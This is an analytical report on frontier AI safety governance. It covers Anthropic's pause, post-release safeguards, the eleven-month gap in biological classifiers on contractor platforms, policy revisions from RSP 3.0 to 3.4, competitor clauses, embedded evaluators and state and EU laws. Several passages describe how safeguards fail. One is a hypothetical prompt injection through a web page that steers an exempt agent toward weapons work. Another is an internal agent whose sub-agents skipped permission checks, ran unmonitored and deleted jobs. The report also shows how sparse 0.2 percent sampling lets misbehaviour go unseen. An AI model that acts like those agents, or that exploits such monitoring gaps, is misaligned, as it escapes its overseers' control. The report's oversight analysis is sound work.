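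Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a pause is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would probably speak out if such a public announcement were misleading. The staff transfers make a sham pause less likely, but they do not rule out a pause that happened to suit the company's schedule.

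Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have risen for other reasons. But if investors expect careful companies to do well, a pause could cost AI companies less than they fear.

Amodei wants the law, rather than companies, to settle part of this decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This would also bind Anthropic's competitors to the if-then rule, which would answer the company's objection to pausing alone.

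Lifland supports giving the government power to block a model, which he considers better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would not require anyone to judge whether safeguards were ready, but it would slow companies equally, however good their safeguards were.

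## Keeping safeguards in force after release

A safeguard that works on release day can fail later. Attackers find new jailbreaks, customers connect the model to new tools, and the company's engineers change the software around it. A safeguard can also be missing from part of the product without anyone noticing, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

### What companies have to keep doing

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic may change the details of its protections against known chemical and biological weapons, but the protections must remain at least as robust over time. The classifiers must also match or exceed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, an early version of the system it uses now. This minimum prevents the company from weakening its protections, but doesn't require it to strengthen them as its models improve. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in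 a hundred allows more harm when the model behind it is more capable.

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its current practice covers protection against both misuse and misaligned behaviour after release, as well as incident response and disclosure.

Monitoring works better when a company can compare requests over time, because an attacker can split a project into questions that each look harmless. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on what the company's report means for cybersecurity. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and it caught several of them only by examining many requests together. Keeping data for 30 days is a drawback for customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of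 theirs, and ai.rud.is expects some heavily regulated organisations to leave.

When monitoring identifies a user who breaks the rules, the company can suspend the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is a poor measure of weapons-related misuse.

Companies also have to reassess the risk when a model changes. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so the duty depends on what counts as a public release. A GreaterWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company broke an earlier version of this rule. According to the post, there is no principled way to count a release to 40 additional organisations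 as public but not the earlier release to launch partners.

OpenAI has a similar duty under European rules. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting it to other software increases the risk.

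The same framework includes a plan for investigating safety incidents and reporting them externally. Staff, users or automated monitoring can flag an incident. Anthropic's policy requires it to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, generally in its next Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months and may leave out events from the 30 days before publication. A failure that begins just after one report's cut-off could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months.

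### Exemptions from the classifiers

In February 2026, Anthropic planned to keep developing its controls on users with exemptions, whom it vets manually. But even an honest exempt user can create a risk. If a scientist's exempt AI agent can browse the internet, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page that make the agent work on a weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get significant help this way. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack other people's agents for ordinary work, since this would give them free use of an expensive model. Nobody is known to have done this on a significant scale, which suggests that it is hard.

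This is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against an attack on one carefully chosen laboratory, which would not need to work at scale and might never become public.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and judge the answers. The classifiers in its new biological safeguards did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quotes the August 2026 Risk Report.

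The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking, which can be useful when staff need to see how a model answers without it, but it also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from this traffic and could find a dangerous conversation only by checking the original transcripts.

Most of the 50,000 people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and their employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. In effect, Anthropic had exempted 50,000 people without the manual vetting it required of its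 customers.

#### What the review found

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the human users had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

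Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is reassuring only if attackers need prolonged help, which Anthropic assumes they do.

The finding is reassuring, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. A scan of users' messages could overlook an innocent-looking question that led to a dangerous answer.

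The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, so an attacker's requests would have looked like normal work, as Anthropic's warning about hiring implies. If one of the 378 flagged transcripts came from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8 percent chance of including it.

#### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

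Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the classifiers were still off. In August it admitted that the earlier report ["did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface"]. It now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

The review found no harm, so the new rating mainly reflects lower confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was the right worry, and was troubled that such mistakes last so long and affect so many conversations.

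Anthropic had a second failure involving its vendors. The contractors who gained unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key. This route stayed open for several weeks and included that model for about two of them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the fast response couldn't make up for the weeks in which it hadn't detected the access itself.

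### How a missing safeguard stays hidden

Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed the contractor gap, because the threat model left out the contractors' platform and nobody had checked whether the classifiers ran there. thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

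With logging off, a platform full of dangerous requests looks the same as one with none. Still, the lack of alerts was a sign of a problem, because some contractors were asking for harmful information as part of their job and working classifiers should have raised alerts regularly. A later scan by Sonnet 5 flagged an average of more than 100 transcripts a month.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the engineering lessons, recommends that logging continue even if blocking stops, so that one setting can't disable both. It also recommends that companies regularly send known harmful test requests through their systems and treat any that aren't blocked as a failure of the safeguard. If Anthropic had extended its existing checks of this kind to the contractors' platform, it could have found the gap in days.

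Test requests help only on routes the company has listed, and Anthropic's other failures suggest its lists were incomplete. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which skipped the usual permission checks and also ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

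In another case, misconfigured filters let transcripts that Anthropic wanted to exclude into the training data for several generations of models. Staff discovered the problem while investigating a recent model's behaviour. In both cases, staff noticed the missing protection only when something else went wrong, though neither case involved biological weapons.

Partial monitoring can create a similar problem. Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic in which models used tools. At that rate, if a model misbehaved in ten separate requests, there would be about a 2 percent chance that the monitors checked any of them. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this traffic.

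Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have more reliable systems, or they may not have looked as carefully.

### Loosening a safeguard after release

A company can launch a model with very strict safeguards and relax them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026. Starting strict is safer because a company can correct a needless refusal later but can't take back an answer that helped an attacker.

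Anthropic's policy allows this kind of change. The company must make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, and it must report noteworthy ones. Fable 5's original blocks went far beyond the policy's minimum, so Anthropic could remove many of them and still comply. The company must also report noteworthy temporary changes, but it makes no matching promise about their risk, even though a temporary outage can last long enough for an attacker to exploit.

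Anthropic made the change mainly to reduce false alarms, and it kept its blocks on dual-use work such as virology. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but the 85 percent cut in blocks measures only the benefit to users. The added risk depends on how many dangerous requests now get an answer. If the original system blocked 10,000 requests and 8,500 of them now get through, the model might give no dangerous answers as a result, or it might give dozens.

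Removing blocks from Fable 5 is riskier because the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. The classifiers account for much of the difference between the two products, so each removed block gives the public a little more of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted users.

A clean record under strict safeguards is weak evidence for relaxing them, since the safeguards may be why nothing happened. The contractor gap is also weak evidence. Tens of thousands of people used the models without biological classifiers and the review found no clear misuse, but most of them were there to do paid work. A public release also reaches people looking for a weapon, who would have a reason to return once they learned that the blocks had been removed.

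## When a company changes or waives its requirements, and who checks

A company can drop a voluntary requirement whenever it wants. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause.

### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

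OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the possibility that another developer will release a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then use that model, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI may respond by reducing the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, but only under four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the competitor has done this.
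- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a low minimum. If the competitor's safeguards blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle meet the condition by blocking 60 percent.

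The reasoning behind the clause works best when the two models are equally capable, but the High level covers a wide range of capability. Suppose the competitor's model gives a novice a 5 percent chance of completing a weapon, and OpenAI's gives the same novice 15 percent. Both models might be rated High, yet an attacker would gain a great deal if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards. The second condition should prevent this if OpenAI measures the difference correctly.

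GovAI explains that Anthropic's clause grew broader over time. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would have to invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

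### What Anthropic had promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised the public that it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

The commitment was weaker than it looked because the competitor clause, in a footnote, made all of it conditional. GovAI notes that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The safeguards Anthropic had promised for its higher levels, ASL-4 and above, were also largely undefined.

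### What version 3.0 separated

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides the old requirements into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and lists the two side by side for each threshold.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
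| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on detecting them | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Argue strongly that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
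| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment, improve red-teaming and publish externally reviewed reports | Protect against top-tier states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

The recommendations are much more demanding than the plans. For example, at the last threshold a company would need controls that even its chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic intends to promote these recommendations through its own example, research and political advocacy, but it does not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

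Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. The rewrite mainly affects future models, for which the old policy would have required stronger protections. GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

#### New commitments related to competitors

The old clause let Anthropic lower a high standard if competitors were careless. Version 3.0 starts from a lower standard and commits Anthropic to raising it in certain situations.

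| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
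| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments will rarely apply. Leading American developers are usually only months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence of a lead. The second commitment applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so it would not apply if five of them had strong protections and a sixth did not.

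Both commitments to delay also depend on the phrase "highly capable", which refers to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help an expert team build a new biological weapon, but could not greatly speed up AI research, would not trigger either one. The if-then rule therefore has almost no remaining requirement to delay because of catastrophic misuse.

#### Risk Reports

Anthropic offers more information to make up for weaker promises. A Risk Report covers all of its public models, and its internal ones if they pose significant additional risk, whereas a system card mainly describes a single model. In the Risk Report, the company must explain how its threat models, test results and safeguards relate to each other, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

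If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, it may still proceed on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It then has to compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic normally only has to inform its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but both must approve the report if the comparison plays a major role in the decision.

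A company that admits its models are dangerous and releases them anyway would at least warn the public. GovAI doubts the warning would have much effect, since a report is less dramatic than a pause. A pause costs the company money, which makes its concern easier to believe.

#### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them.

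Anthropic has met several goals. By 2 April, it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data longer could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects was a fairly easy goal, which Anthropic then replaced with more detailed ones.

A harder goal was for Anthropic to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this by 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, after a comparison with bounties on Anthropic's biological classifiers between April and September. The Roadmap seems to have encouraged useful work here, although Anthropic might have built the method without it.

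### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes.

| Version and date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold and how Anthropic uses internal feedback; makes explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
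| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review, requires its approval of reviewers, and guarantees it regular briefings |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new weapons and refines the rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4, 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; lets reports stop at a date up to 30 days before publication; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; lets several reviewers divide a report between them; limits who must see the full report |

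Version 3.2 matters most for independent checks because it gives new powers to the Trust, a body outside the company's management. The Trust can now demand a review even if the chief executive sees no need for one.

Some other changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share full Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must see the full report, and the others get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each report, whereas version 3.4 requires only comprehensive internal feedback.

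Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 remained the current policy.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

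In Anthropic's view, its first policy had pushed the company to develop better classifiers, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened. Its models passed the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. That uncertainty was enough to justify adding safeguards to its own models, though it was a weak basis for asking everyone else to do the same.

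Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". This example is only partly relevant, because the next standard in the old policy corresponded to Level 4, which could still be too expensive for a single company without being impossible for everyone.

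### Holden Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 and has defended it in more detail than the company has. His most interesting argument is about the old policy's incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic into a long and expensive pause, so staff were under pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

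He also thinks that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, like making models hard to jailbreak on a few dangerous subjects, which many teams worked together to do. The goal of protecting the weights against the strongest states within a couple of years was too ambitious, and it left staff choosing between projects unlikely to succeed and small improvements. A rigid promise can also misdirect effort. For example, a company might concentrate on protecting its weights and neglect ordinary security weaknesses.

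Karnofsky never saw unilateral pauses as a main purpose of these policies. He accepts that the new flexibility also allows a company to do nothing, but he hopes readers will compare companies' Risk Reports and Roadmaps and put pressure on companies whose documents are weak.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it supports more than one remedy. If a company's staff can't judge fairly whether a threshold has been crossed because the consequences are so burdensome, the company could remove the consequences, as Anthropic did, or let someone else judge. The second option would have kept the requirement, though in February 2026 few outside organisations had the access or experience to do this.

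### Whether a removable requirement binds

Critics argue that a promise to stop is valuable only if it holds when stopping requires a major sacrifice. Anthropic restructured its policy before its models reached the higher levels, and so before keeping the promise could have required much sacrifice. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, someone might have joined the company because of the old policy, or opposed a stricter law because voluntary commitments seemed to be working.

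Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy gives outsiders little protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but then became more positive. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the change did less harm than it seemed to.

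GovAI compared three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause when the time came, but this would reward it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. GovAI preferred the third because it was honest.

Honesty is an advantage, since a promise nobody intends to keep can mislead governments and the public. But GovAI identified promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. The collective action problem is a good reason not to promise a pause of several years, but a much weaker reason not to promise board approval for releases.

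The argument was still going on in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a public exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the rewrite among the decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and listed costly decisions that had improved safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's AI law. He argued that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

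Johnson reported the following month that Anthropic had delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks. The delay supports Amodei's position because it shows that the company can still slow down without a rule. It does not fully address Calvin's concern about what Anthropic would do when it preferred not to slow down.

### OpenAI's promised revision

OpenAI is also rewriting its requirements. In August 2026 it promised a revision to suit more capable models, but it had not published one by early December, so the definitions from April 2025 were still the latest.

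OpenAI is changing its highest threshold just after a model reached it, which creates the same problem as Anthropic's rewrite. It has good reasons to make changes, because the 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model and OpenAI has since had to choose some. A useful revision would state those safeguards and what must stop while the company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. If OpenAI instead raises the threshold so that models like Astra no longer reach it, critics will have a stronger case that these requirements aren't binding.

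### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent a reader from judging whether the conclusions are right. Because "highly capable" again refers to AI research, a heavily redacted report on a model that had crossed both weapons thresholds might need no outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request one.

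At least one reviewer would have to see every section, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers would assess the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

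Anthropic has arranged reviews that the rule did not yet require. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined part of the August report, using a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

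An early warning threshold comes before serious danger, so METR could accept the overall conclusion and still think that Anthropic had been too slow to raise the alarm. The disagreement supports Karnofsky's point that companies find it hard to judge their own thresholds, even after Anthropic had made crossing them much less burdensome.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result by redacting it.

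About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review could show that Anthropic published a report late, but not that the report's conclusion was wrong. The August report also includes Claude's review of the company's case on misalignment. Claude may catch mistakes, but it is hardly an independent check on its own safety.

### Assessors inside the companies

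A reviewer who reads only a company's report can miss whatever the company missed. Anthropic's February report left out the contractors' platform where the biological classifiers were off, so a reviewer could have found every argument in the report sound and still missed the gap. Someone has to see the company's systems and talk to its staff to find such a gap.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic compares the six METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

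OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most just before a release, when a critical finding would be most useful.

METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to tell whether two models with the same label received similar protection. But it has less power than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a warning, but the company's leaders decide how to respond and whether to invite METR back.

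### The auditors due by the end of 2026

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

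An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have their auditors. Until then, each auditor may have to work from the company's own policy. Such an audit could show that a company had kept its promises, but a company that promised less would find it easier to pass.

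### What the laws require

According to GovAI, company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which a Code of Practice explains in detail. All three laws make parts of the voluntary system mandatory.

| Rules | On thresholds | On safeguards | Who sets the capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk | They must describe how they apply safeguards based on those assessments, and follow what they publish | The developer |
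| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | They must apply safeguards and proceed only if they find the remaining risk acceptable | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

None of these rules sets the level of ability at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory, such as how much help a model can give with a weapon. The numbers they contain serve other purposes. SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers have the most duties, and it defines a catastrophe partly by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage.

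The EU Code comes closest to an if-then rule, because a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable has to hold the model back, restrict it or take other steps to reduce the risk. But the signatory writes the criteria for what is acceptable. New York's legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

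SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can also fine a developer that does not follow its own framework. This makes the framework harder to ignore, but the law does little to stop a developer from weakening it.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a separate framework for regulators. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticised Anthropic's for containing no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both the separate document and the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. If the legal duty applies only to the separate framework, Anthropic could depart from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking that duty.

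### Letting government set the levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 proposal, would have public authorities set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. A company could no longer lower a threshold's requirements because a competitor had, since the same requirements would apply to both. It would also have less to gain from rewriting its own policy just before a model reached a higher level.

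The proposal would not make the levels easier to define. Anthropic needed two revisions in under five months to clarify one threshold, and a government would probably take longer to correct a similar mistake. Officials would also need evidence that only the developers have, so access like METR's would still be necessary. A fixed list of safeguards could go out of date quickly, as a test based on hours of human red-teaming would have done in 2026.

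Anthropic prefers a more flexible system, in which outside bodies would determine which developers have to argue that their models are safe and which of those arguments are good enough. Developers would still choose their safeguards but would no longer judge whether they were sufficient. This would deal with the conflict of interest and leave room for new methods, although two outside bodies might reach different decisions on the same evidence.

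GovAI argued that if Anthropic really sees this as a collective action problem, it should push harder for strong regulation. The company has since circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Mowshowitz, the draft was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, an existing proposal, and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he was unsure it was better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that the government would have to meet an extremely high standard before it could block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.
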